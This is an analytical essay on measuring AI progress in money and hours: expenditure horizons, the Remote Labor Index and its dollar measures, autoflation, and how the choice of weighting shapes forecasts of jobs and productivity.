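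Six AI models started from a record training time of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on experiments. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a more efficient setup would cost much less. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest improvement, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, because some of the changes were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. Even the longest of these horizons is small compared with the roughly $250,000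 worth of labor that people have put into the speedrun. Both companies have since released stronger models.

The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Quadrupling the human cost in the middle row roughly quadruples the horizons. Lowering it to $1,000 shortens them by factors of 28 and 14 and reverses the order of the two models. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 limit on a run, so it presumably depends on the assumption that the agent would have made no more progress with the extra money.

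### How it differs from a price horizon

A price horizon summarizes an agent's successes and failures on many tasks, each with a price for the human's work. It doesn't include the agent's spending. An expenditure horizon is measured on a single problem with a continuous score, with the agent's spending and the human's on the same axis.

Suppose a person would charge $2,500 to make a program 1% faster. If an agent makes no progress until it has spent $3,000 and then achieves the full 1%, it has completed a $2,500 task, which counts as a success for a price horizon. But its expenditure horizon is zero, because the person would have achieved more at every budget.

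Suppose the agent achieves the 1% for $800 and then stalls. Its expenditure horizon is $2,500, the budget at which the person catches up. It saves $1,700 ($2,500 − $800). METR's review of capability metrics treats this saving as a separate measure, and it is closer to the agent's economic value. An agent that needed $2,400 to reach the same point would have the same expenditure horizon but save only $100.

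According to the review, time is a natural measure of human effort alone, but money is more natural when human and agent spending share an axis. An agent's running time is a poor common measure because it varies with the company that hosts the model, and a developer can run many copies at once. Experiments also cost money without taking up anyone's working hours. Dollars can combine wages, running costs and chips, and a laboratory has to allocate dollars between people and agents.

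Dividing by a wage converts the result back to hours. At $150 an hour, Opus 4.8's $3,300 equals 22 hours of a researcher's time. METR calls this conversion somewhat awkward when much of the budget goes on experiments, because it counts money spent renting chips as hours of work that nobody did.

An expenditure horizon exists only as long as people overtake the agent at some larger budget. If the agent does better at every budget, the human and agent performance curves never cross, but the ratio of human cost to agent cost for the same result would still be meaningful.

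### Whether rising running costs flatter the trend

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that rising costs may make the time-horizon trend overstate progress. If new models complete longer tasks partly because each attempt costs more, the trend reflects bigger budgets as well as better models, and progress at a constant budget would be slower. An agent that needed $500 of computing to replace $400 of labor would be of little practical use, however long its horizon.

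The reply to Ord is that successful runs cost about 3% of what human labor would cost at each model's horizon, and that share has not trended upward. At a wage of $100 an hour, that is $3 for a model with a one-hour horizon and $120 for a model with a 40-hour horizon. The cost of a run therefore rises exponentially, as Ord suspects, but so does the cost of the human labor it would replace. The trend in horizons would lose its economic meaning only if agents' costs grew faster than their horizons, and the 3% figure suggests they have not.

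However, the figure covers only successful runs. At a 50% success rate, an agent fails on average once for every success. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, the total is 6% of the human cost. If they cost three times as much because the agent keeps trying until it reaches a limit, the total is 12%. Someone also has to check which runs succeeded. On tasks with automatic tests, the agent still costs far less than a human after these additions, but checking could cost much more than running the agent when an expert has to read a long report.

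A low cost ratio also doesn't show how much of the growth in horizons came from larger budgets. A model could have doubled its horizon by increasing its spending from 0.5% of the human cost to 3%, and the ratio would still be low. The lack of an upward trend in the ratio is evidence against this. Stronger evidence is that Kwa and colleagues gave models enough tokens (the units of text they process) for their success rates to level off, so extra spending would have gained little.

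That may not hold everywhere. METR's review quotes the UK AI Security Institute as saying that success rates in its tests were too high to calculate a time horizon without a cap of 2.5 million tokens. But the review also cites McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models gain mainly from completing more tasks more reliably, not from using their budgets more efficiently.

A direct test would be to calculate every model's horizon under several caps on spending per run, say 1%, 3% and 10% of the human cost of the task. If the doubling time were about the same under each cap, bigger budgets could not explain the trend. If it were much longer under the tighter caps, Ord would be right that part of the progress came from spending more.

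## How fast progress appears under each measure

When a time horizon doubles at a steady pace, the score climbs quickly while the horizon passes through the task lengths that carry most of the weight, and slowly before and after. Most of a benchmark's tasks are short, but long tasks account for most of its hours, so an unweighted score climbs earlier than a time-weighted one.

### One path of improvement, several curves

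Suppose the human completion times in a benchmark are lognormal, meaning their logarithms are normally distributed. The median time is 4 hours and the mean is 8.63 hours, as in GDPval's full set. Suppose also that an AI system completes every task shorter than some limit and fails every longer one, and that better systems have higher limits.

| Limit | Unweighted score | Time-weighted score | Wage-weighted score if long tasks pay more per hour |
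|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 11% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 25% | 16% |
| 16 hours | 87% | 45% | 33% |
| 32 hours | 95% | 67% | 55% |
| 64 hours | 99% | 84% | 75% |

When the limit rises from 4 to 8 hours, the unweighted score gains 21 points and the time-weighted score gains 14. When it rises from 16 to 32 hours, the unweighted score gains about 8 points and the time-weighted score about 22. Although the limit doubles both times, progress appears to slow if we count tasks and to speed up if we count hours.

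The gap between the two curves has a simple form. Let m be the median task length and v the variance of the logarithm of task length. For a lognormal distribution, the mean is m × e^(v/2), so:

v = 2 ln(mean / median) = 2 ln(8.63 / 4) = 1.54

The number of tasks with log length x is proportional to exp(−(x − ln m)² / 2v). To count hours instead of tasks, multiply by the length of each task, which is eˣ. Completing the square in the exponent gives:

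exp(−(x − ln m)² / 2v) × eˣ = constant × exp(−(x − ln m − v)² / 2v)

This is the same bell curve with its center moved up by v. Weighting by hours therefore has the same effect as making every task eᵛ times as long. Here eᵛ is (8.63 / 4)², or 4.65, so the time-weighted score at a limit of 18.6 hours equals the unweighted score at 4 hours. In doublings of the limit:

delay = 2 × log₂(mean / median) = 2.2 doublings

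At a doubling time of 4 months, the time-weighted score reaches any given level about nine months after the unweighted score does.

The delay depends only on the ratio of the mean length to the median. In OmegaUse-OfficeVal, where the mean is 2.32 hours and the median is 2.03, the delay is 0.4 doublings, or about six weeks at the same pace. In the Remote Labor Index, where the mean is 28.9 hours and the median is 11.5, it would be 2.7 doublings if longer projects were harder for AI.

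The lognormal curve fits most of GDPval well. It puts a quarter of the tasks below 1.7 hours and a quarter above 9.2, compared with published quartiles of 2 and 8. But it includes too few very long tasks. Its standard deviation is 16.5 hours, while the real one is 24.7, so the last part of the rise in the time-weighted score would probably take longer than the table suggests.

Hourly rates change the delay if they rise or fall with task length. If the typical price is proportional to tᵇ, where t is the task's length, the dollar-weighted bell curve moves up by bv instead of v, and the delay becomes 2.2 × b doublings. The delay is 2.8 doublings with b = 1.25, the value used in the last column of the table, and would be 1.8 with b = 0.8. Random variation in prices has little effect on the delay in a large set of tasks, because it averages out among tasks of the same length.

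The Remote Labor Index reports a correlation of 0.785 between log price and log hours, which allows a rough estimate of b. The published means and medians imply standard deviations of 1.52 for log price and 1.36 for log hours, so b is about 0.785 × 1.52 / 1.36, or 0.88. At that value, a freelance project that takes twice as long pays about 8% less per hour. If that held for GDPval's tasks, the delay in dollars would be 1.9 doublings, slightly shorter than the delay in hours, but salaried work may well follow a different pattern.

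### When success declines gradually

Real systems fail some short tasks and complete some longer ones. The time-weighted score still trails by 2.2 doublings if the success rate depends only on the ratio of task length to the system's time horizon, because weighting by hours has the same effect as making every task 4.65 times as long. But the gap in percentage points shrinks, because each doubling of the horizon adds less to either score than it would with a sharp cutoff.

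How much it shrinks depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The next table applies two slopes to the same lognormal set. The steep slope is typical of the models that METR tests, whose 80% horizon is about a fifth of their 50% horizon. The gentle slope comes from a large study of ordinary office work.

| Time horizon | Steep slope: unweighted | Steep slope: time-weighted | Gentle slope: unweighted | Gentle slope: time-weighted |
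|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | 25% | 50% | 46% |
| 8 hours | 62% | 36% | 52% | 48% |
| 16 hours | 73% | 47% | 54% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 81% | 59% | 56% | 52% |

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, found the gentle slope. The researchers took 6,648 job tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, keeping those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned them into about 12,000 concrete assignments, and each assignment went to five of 41 models. People with experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more, meaning that a manager could use the answer without edits, counted as a success.

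The models succeeded 60% of the time overall. When a task was ten times as long, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate) fell by only 0.27, which would lower a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues calculated a drop of 1.08 from METR's data. The steep slope in the table is equivalent to a drop of 1.98, which is larger because it describes one model at a time.

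Their tasks have a median length of 2.75 hours and a mean of 10.61, so the lognormal formula gives a delay of 3.9 doublings, much longer than GDPval's. But weighting by hours would lower the overall success rate only from 60% to about 52%, a far smaller drop than the delay alone would suggest.

A flat curve also makes progress look faster when it is measured by doubling time. Mertens and colleagues found that the task length at which frontier models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months between mid-2024 and late 2025. Over the same period, success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, which sounds much slower. The two figures are consistent because doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27 × log₁₀ 2, or 0.08, and the models gained that much every 2.7 months. With the slope of 1.08, a doubling would lower the log-odds by 0.33, and models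 improving at the same rate would need about 11 months to make up for it. The researchers therefore prefer to report the change in success rates, which is clearly the better choice for a task set with a flat curve.

Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length (slopes of 0.28 and 0.27), as the delay formula assumes. Larger models beat smaller ones mostly on short tasks. The slope also varied by job family. It was steepest in personal care and service, at 0.39, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero in 11 of the 22 families, including legal work.

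Success on office work may decline more than these results indicate. The workers estimated the hours themselves, usually after seeing the AI's answers, and errors in the hours flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's data, which seems unlikely. The design of the assignments is a bigger problem. Each one fits in about 150 words, includes all the necessary information and asks for an answer of at most 700 words. If a job takes a person 25 hours because the information is scattered among colleagues and files, such an assignment leaves out most of the work that takes up those hours.

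### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index avoids this weakness because it uses whole freelance projects, with the client's brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. Its 240 projects took over 6,000 hours and cost $143,991 in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the longest took 450 hours and the most expensive cost $22,500. The automation rate is the unweighted share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

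Mazeika and colleagues published both the automation rate and the dollars earned in October 2025:

| Agent | Projects completed | Unweighted score | Dollars earned | Wage-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 (command line) | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
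| GPT-5 (computer use) | 2 | 0.8% | $858 | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned $322 more. With computer-use tools, GPT-5 completed two projects and earned the same amount as Grok 4 did from five. The two measures can therefore disagree about which agent did better. But one more project at the average price of $633 would have put Grok 4's earnings ahead in both comparisons, so these results are weak evidence of which agent is better at expensive work.

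Every agent completed a smaller share of the projects by dollar value than by number. This is weaker evidence than it seems that AI failed on expensive work in particular. Half the projects cost $200 or less, and a few expensive ones raise the average, so an agent that completes a few projects at random will usually earn a smaller share of the dollars than its share of the projects. If prices are lognormal, there is more than a one-in-four chance that six random projects would total $1,720 or less. The most expensive project accounts for 16% of the total dollar value. If Manus had also completed that project, its wage-weighted score would have risen from 1.2% to 17%, and its unweighted score from 2.5% to 2.9%.

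The low starting point partly reflects the choice of projects. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects. They also checked every success by hand but only 50 of the failures. They found no mistakes among those 50, which is consistent with a false-failure rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, Manus's true score could have been about 8%.

### The automation rate through 2026

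| Date | Best published result | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The first published figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), that figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, and it would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all the remaining projects. The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also gives about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

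The best score rose by 13 points in the eight months to July and by 25 points in the next four. In points per month, progress became about four times as fast. In log-odds, it sped up much less, from about 0.24 to 0.33 a month. The same step in log-odds adds more points near 50% than near zero, so some of the apparent surge in late 2026 comes from the score having moved closer to 50%.

Changes in the agents' working conditions account for another part of the rise. The first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. Brand and Burnham report that the benchmark's developers added software and extended the time limit considerably before testing Claude Opus 4.5. For the July results, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a graphics processor when the project needed one. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it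 back for revision. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more.

Nobody has published a rerun of the October agents under the July conditions, so it is unknown how much of the rise is due to better models. The setup can matter too, since GPT-5 completed four projects in October with one set of tools and two with the other. Comparisons within a single round are safer. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with similar tools and the same time limit, though with three times the budget.

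Measuring progress also requires keeping the same judge. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models, to which human evaluators had given a combined success rate of 3.3%. Its scores for newer models were far too high. It scored Opus 4.8 at 18.8% and GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, whereas human evaluators scored them at 8.3% and 6.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly, but its score for Opus 4.8 implied a nearly sixfold improvement over the earlier models, compared with about 2.5-fold under human evaluation.

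### What the missing dollar figures could show

Nobody appears to have published dollars-earned figures for the newer models. Scale Labs, the benchmark's other developer, defines the measure on its leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, but lists only automation rates there.

An automation rate of 41.3% is compatible with a wide range of dollar shares. If prices are lognormal, the cheapest 41.3% of the projects account for about 4% of the dollars and the most expensive 41.3% account for about 90%. The wage-weighted score for Fable 5.2 lies between these two figures.

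There is some evidence that it isn't near the bottom of that range. For the three models in the July round, the success rate was flat or rose slightly with human completion time, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon doesn't suit this benchmark. Current models still failed at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. If success doesn't fall with length, the time-weighted score doesn't lag the unweighted one and may even be slightly ahead of it. Prices rise with hours, so the wage-weighted score was probably not far behind, unless the models failed on the few most expensive projects.

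This result also supports Mertens and colleagues' finding that success on varied work depends only weakly on task length. The two studies have different weaknesses, and the Remote Labor Index, unlike theirs, doesn't reduce long jobs to short written answers. The sharp limit is a reasonable starting point for software tasks, but it would badly overstate the delay for a mixed set of freelance projects.

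### Autoflation

Autoflation, the other dollar measure in the Remote Labor Index, is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of getting all the projects done:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs) / (sum of the human costs)

The cheapest successful cost for each project is the lower of the professional's price and the cost of running an AI system that completes it. If a system fails, its cost for that project counts as infinite, so the professional's price applies.

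The toy set from the beginning has a spreadsheet priced at $200, a contract review at $300 and a leaflet at $30. Suppose one AI system completes the contract review for $10 and the leaflet for $40. Its wage-weighted score is 62%. A client would use it for the contract review but still hire a person for the spreadsheet, which it can't complete, and for the leaflet, which a person makes for less. The set now costs $200 + $10 + $30, or $240, so autoflation is 1 − 240/530, or 55%. If a second system then completes the spreadsheet for $20, the set costs $60 and autoflation rises to 89%, although neither system can complete all three tasks.

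This is a price index over a fixed bundle, like a consumer price index that tracks the cost of the same basket of groceries. If the bundle costs 100 at first, it costs 45 after the first system and 11 after the second. Expensive projects have more influence because they make up more of the original bill. Scale Labs' "cost savings" measure instead averages the percentage saved on each project, so every project counts equally. In the example, the first system saves 97% on the contract and nothing on the other two, for an average of 32%, compared with a 55% drop in the price index.

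Autoflation covers all the tested systems together and can't fall when new ones arrive, provided the old ones stay available at the same price. In October 2025 it was between about 1% and 4.6%. The lower figure is what Manus alone would have saved if each success had cost the full $30. The upper figure assumes that no two agents completed the same project and that running them cost nothing.

The cost of running AI mattered little then, because the average attempt cost $2.34. It matters more at 2026 budgets. On the lognormal fit, about 42% of the projects cost less than $150, so a run that used up Fable 5's whole budget would save nothing on them, even if it succeeded. Lower token prices increase the saving. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor. If a successful run on a $200 project used to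 cost $100, the same run now costs $80, and the saving grows from $100 to $120 without any change in what the model can do.

The formula also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. A client who doesn't know in advance which projects will succeed has to pay for all of them. At a success rate of 15.8%, a completed project takes an average of 6.3 attempts. If each attempt used the full $150, a completed project would cost $949, more than the average professional's fee. At 41.3% and the same spending, it would cost $363. A higher success rate can therefore considerably lower the cost of each completed project, but autoflation reflects only the additional projects completed.

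### Fixed and current prices

Both dollar measures in the Remote Labor Index use the prices the professionals originally charged. If AI makes some of the work much cheaper, these prices go out of date, and updating them can make a better system look worse.

Suppose that once an AI system can complete a task in the toy set, the price of that task falls to the cost of running the system. The contract review then costs $10 and the spreadsheet $20.

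| Tasks that AI completes | Share of dollars at original prices | Share of dollars at current prices |
|---|---|---|
| Contract review | 57% | 4% |
| Contract review and spreadsheet | 94% | 50% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

At current prices, the contract review accounts for only $10 of the $240 bill. The leaflet made up 6% of the original bill, but it makes up half of the current one because AI can do the other two tasks. Work that AI can't do becomes a larger share of the total because it stays expensive.

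The same thing happens on the path of improvement in the lognormal model. Suppose that every hour of work originally costs the same, and that the price of a task falls to 3% of its human cost when AI can do it, in line with METR's estimate for successful runs. At original prices, the wage-weighted score equals the time-weighted one:

| Limit | Share of dollars at original prices | Share of dollars at current prices |
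|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 11% | 0.4% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 1.0% |
| 16 hours | 45% | 2.4% |
| 32 hours | 67% | 5.7% |
| 64 hours | 84% | 14% |

At a limit of 32 hours, AI could already do two-thirds of the original work, but a reader of the last column might think it had hardly begun to matter.

These figures keep the amount of work fixed, but people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. If clients ordered ten contract reviews at $10 instead of one at $300, contract reviews would make up $100 of a $330 total, or 30%. Clients would have to order 30 to spend as much on them as before. Prices may also fall by less than this, since an AI company with few competitors can charge well above its running costs.

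Original prices are better for following the ability of AI systems over time, because the score then changes only when the results do. But they become outdated, and the longer they stay in use, the less the score reflects what people currently pay. Current prices are for measuring how much of today's spending goes to work that AI can do. An analyst who updates the prices should also recalculate the older systems' scores with them. Otherwise, a system that still completes only the contract review would appear to have dropped from 57% to 4%.

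Hours don't have this problem, because the contract review remains a two-hour task even when its price falls to $10. But once professionals routinely use AI, it becomes harder to find people to time without it, so the hours for new tasks may be less reliable than for old ones.

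## Choosing the measure for a forecasting question

A forecaster should first decide whether a question is about time, money or something that neither measures well. These are the usual matches:

| What the question is about | Measure that fits |
|---|---|
| The longest project AI can finish alone | Hours as a scale |
| Working hours or jobs exposed to AI | Hours as a weight |
| Output, revenue or the wage bill | Dollars as a weight |
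| Automation of AI research | Speed of research |
| Dangerous abilities | A separate result for each ability |
| Unpaid work | Hours as a weight |
| How much better AI gets for its current users | Actual use as a weight |

### How long a project AI can finish alone

The time horizon fits this question because it is already stated in hours of human work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) shows how to use it and where it fails. In February 2026, its author picked three tasks from an Epoch researcher's job and forecast when AI would get each one right on the first try.

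Forecasts in hours go out of date quickly. One forecaster estimated when AI could rebuild the interactive website for an economic model with over forty parameters, which would take a person several days. AI time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete measured in human working time, were then about six hours. At two doublings a year they would reach roughly a day by December, so the forecaster gave a 10% chance of success by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027. Progress has been faster than that, and the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR researcher found within about a month that software forecasts made in mid-January were much too conservative.

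Another of the three tasks was to copy a finished article from Google Docs into two publishing systems. It takes a person only two hours, yet the author didn't expect AI to have an even chance of doing it until mid-2028. A task's length is informative only when compared with a horizon for the same kind of work, and this task involves operating a computer by sight, where horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures. A five-hour headline horizon therefore corresponds to 3 to 7.5 minutes for this kind of work. Reaching two hours takes 4 to 5.3 doublings, or 2 to 2.7 years at two doublings a year, which agrees with the author's guess. If these horizons doubled every 3.6 months instead, it would take 14 to 19 months.

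This is also the weak point of forecasts that extrapolate from horizons to AI in general. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year. Its median forecast is three years until artificial general intelligence, although the author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. The author acknowledges that METR's benchmark covers only coding tasks, on which AI companies concentrate. Horizons may grow at the same rate on other work, but the forecast also depends on how much shorter those horizons are to begin with.

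A forecasting question also needs to define "alone". In its January Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) estimated horizons from real use of its Claude models. When businesses called the models through software, the success rate fell to 50% at tasks of 3.5 hours. In the chat app, the fitted line would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. Chat users can correct the model along the way, which breaks a long task into short ones. They also choose which tasks to bring, and Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded. The 19-hour figure is therefore an estimate for people and Claude working together on tasks that people thought worth trying.

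### How much working time is exposed

Hours are the natural weight for questions about working time because they count each worker's time equally. Weighting by wages would understate the effect on low-paid workers, who may face the most disruption. Digital Scholarship's *Generative AI and the Future of Work in America* quotes an earlier McKinsey forecast that activities taking up to 30% of US working hours could be automated by 2030. McKinsey also found that workers in lower-wage jobs were up to 14 times more likely to need a new occupation than the best-paid.

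California Insider's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* reports a newer McKinsey estimate that AI could replace 57% of US work hours. McKinsey also estimates that large-scale adoption could generate up to $2.9 trillion a year by 2030. A forecaster can't use an average wage to convert one figure into the other, because the hours figure covers what the technology could do and the dollar figure depends on how many companies adopt it and reorganize their work.

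Counting exposed jobs instead of hours requires an arbitrary threshold. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and finds that 42% of US jobs qualify. If the share of activities AI could do in every job rose from 45% to 55%, this measure would jump from 0% to 100%.

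Anthropic's "effective AI coverage" does not use the threshold. For each occupation, it adds up Claude's success rates on the tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. Claude conversations cover only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of these, reading and entering data, takes up most of the job, so the occupation's effective coverage is among the highest. Microbiologists' effective coverage is lower than their share of covered tasks, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes most of their time.

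"Exposed" can also mean only that people use AI. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a question on the prediction market site Manifold, comes from an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It resolves on a future edition of a St. Louis Fed study, or a similar one, that estimates the share of work hours assisted by generative AI. The experts predicted 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027, and their median forecast for 2030 was 18%. Manifold traders put the 2030 median between 20% and 25%. This share is a good measure of adoption but not of automation, because somebody still works each assisted hour and the share could reach 100% without AI replacing anyone.

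### Output and the case for dollar weights

Suppose an economy uses 10 million hours of clerical work at $20 an hour and 2 million hours of legal work at $80.

| | Hours | Share of hours | Pay | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 10 million | 83% | $200 million | 56% |
| Lawyers | 2 million | 17% | $160 million | 44% |

If AI saves 30% of the time in law alone, it frees 0.6 million hours worth $48 million, which is 5% of total hours and 13% of total pay. If it saves 30% of the time in clerical work alone, the saving is 25% of total hours and 17% of total pay.

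For a forecast of output, the 13% is the better figure. If wages reflect what an extra hour of work adds to output, an extra legal hour adds about $80. If AI makes L hours of work as productive as L × (1 + g) hours were before, the effect is like adding gL hours. At a wage of w, output Y therefore rises by about w × gL. Dividing by Y gives:

growth in output ≈ (wL / Y) × g

The fraction wL / Y is the work's share of all costs. For small changes, the productivity gain g is nearly the same as the percentage saving in cost, which leads to the usual rule:

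growth in output ≈ cost share × cost saving

Weighting by hours would give the right answer only if an hour of every kind of work added the same amount.

Economists call this rule Hulten's theorem. If markets are competitive and efficient, the producer's sales divided by GDP are enough to estimate the effect of a small improvement, to a first approximation. David Baqaee, in an essay for EconomicDynamics (2021), explains that this surprised economists because one might expect the effect to depend also on how easily buyers can find substitutes or how long the supply chains are. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the theorem to AI by multiplying the fraction of tasks affected by the average cost saving on them.

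To forecast GDP from the 13%, a forecaster has to make two adjustments. Wages are only part of the cost of production, so with a labor share of 57%, saving 13% of pay is equivalent to saving 7.6% of output. The forecaster also has to subtract the AI's cost. If the AI costs $8 million and saves $48 million of lawyers' time, the net saving is $40 million, or 11% of pay.

An AI company's revenue would be much lower than the $48 million, which is roughly the most that clients would pay for the saved time. If competition pushed the price down to 3% of the human cost, the share METR found for successful runs, AI companies would earn $1.4 million. Forecasting revenue therefore also requires forecasting AI prices and market shares.

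The wage bill might not fall by $48 million either. Lawyers may take on more cases, and their pay can rise if the work AI can't do becomes more valuable. A wage forecast can therefore use a wage-weighted score as an input, but it also has to account for these changes in caseload and pay.

### Published productivity estimates

Economists using similar formulas reach very different forecasts of AI's effect on productivity, mostly because they use different inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 points.

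The most detailed weights come from a research note by Anthropic on productivity gains. The company had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken with and without AI. On average, Claude estimated that a task would take 1.4 hours without AI, worth $55 in wages, and that AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic then weighted each task by the share of time that its occupation spends on it and by the occupation's share of the US wage bill. It assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. This method gives an extra 1.8% a year in labor productivity over ten years, with software developers contributing 19% of the total.

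The weighting is sound, since it counts wages only once. The time savings are less reliable. They leave out the work people do after the conversation ends, such as checking the answer. Claude's time estimates also had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times on 1,000 software tasks, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Anthropic assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that the models don't improve, and it says the figure is not a prediction.

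In the January report, Anthropic multiplied the time savings by Claude's success rates, which lowered the estimate from 1.8 points a year to 1.2 for chat use and 1.0 for business use through software.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows the risk of applying a formula for small changes to a large one. It multiplies a 19.9% share of exposed tasks by a labor share of 0.57 and a 175% productivity boost, for a gain of about 20% over a decade. But if workers produce 2.75 times as much per hour, the cost of their work falls by 64%, and using that figure instead of 175% gives a gain of 7%. The two calculations agree when the change is small, but here they differ almost threefold. The 20% would be right only if the exposed tasks could substitute perfectly for all other work.

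### Why the rule fails for large changes

The more legal work AI does, the less another legal document is worth if nobody has time to file it. How quickly its value falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a lack of another. At σ = 0, the economy needs the two in fixed proportions. Suppose AI multiplies the output of legal work by k, lawyers start with a share a of total pay, and all workers stay in their occupations. A standard production function then gives:

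new output / old output = [(1 − a) + a × k^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 the formula becomes k^a. The table applies it to the clerks and lawyers, where a is 44%:

| Cost saving in legal work | Cost share × saving | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if σ = 0.5 | Growth if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 13% | 13% | 15% | 17% |
| 90% | 40% | 28% | 67% | 178% |
| 100% | 44% | 29% | 80% | unlimited |

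The simple rule is accurate for a 10% saving at any elasticity. But the answer for a 90% saving ranges from 28% to 178% depending on the elasticity, and knowing the exact cost share doesn't help much. At σ = 0.3, savings beyond 90% add almost nothing because the clerks have become the bottleneck.

Baqaee illustrates the problem with US electricity production and Walmart, which have about the same sales, roughly 3% of GDP. Under the theorem, small disruptions to either one have the same effect. But a large power failure would do far more damage than the closure of a retailer, because shoppers can go elsewhere. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, found that allowing for such effects almost tripled the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks. Bottlenecks also slow growth in good times. The shift of US spending toward slow-improving industries reduced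 total productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

Jones and Tonetti work out the extreme case, in which AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer. If AI did half of all paid work (a third of GDP), the formula gives a gain of about 19% at σ = 0.3, though they report 18%.

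Their calculation holds the other two-thirds of the economy fixed, so the people whose work AI takes over do no other work. If all of them could move to the remaining tasks and be worth as much there as before, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ) and the gain would be 78%. That is too optimistic, since few programmers can quickly retrain as electricians, but over a decade the gain should fall between the two estimates. How fast people can change jobs may matter as much to a long-range forecast as the elasticity does.

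The choice of elasticity (σ) has a similar effect on Anthropic's estimate. The original estimate of 1.8 points corresponds to σ = 1 for the tasks within each occupation. It falls to 0.7–0.9 points at σ = 0.5 and rises to 2.2–2.6 points at σ = 1.5. When failures are also included, the estimate at σ = 0.5 is 0.8 points for chat use and 0.6 points for business use.

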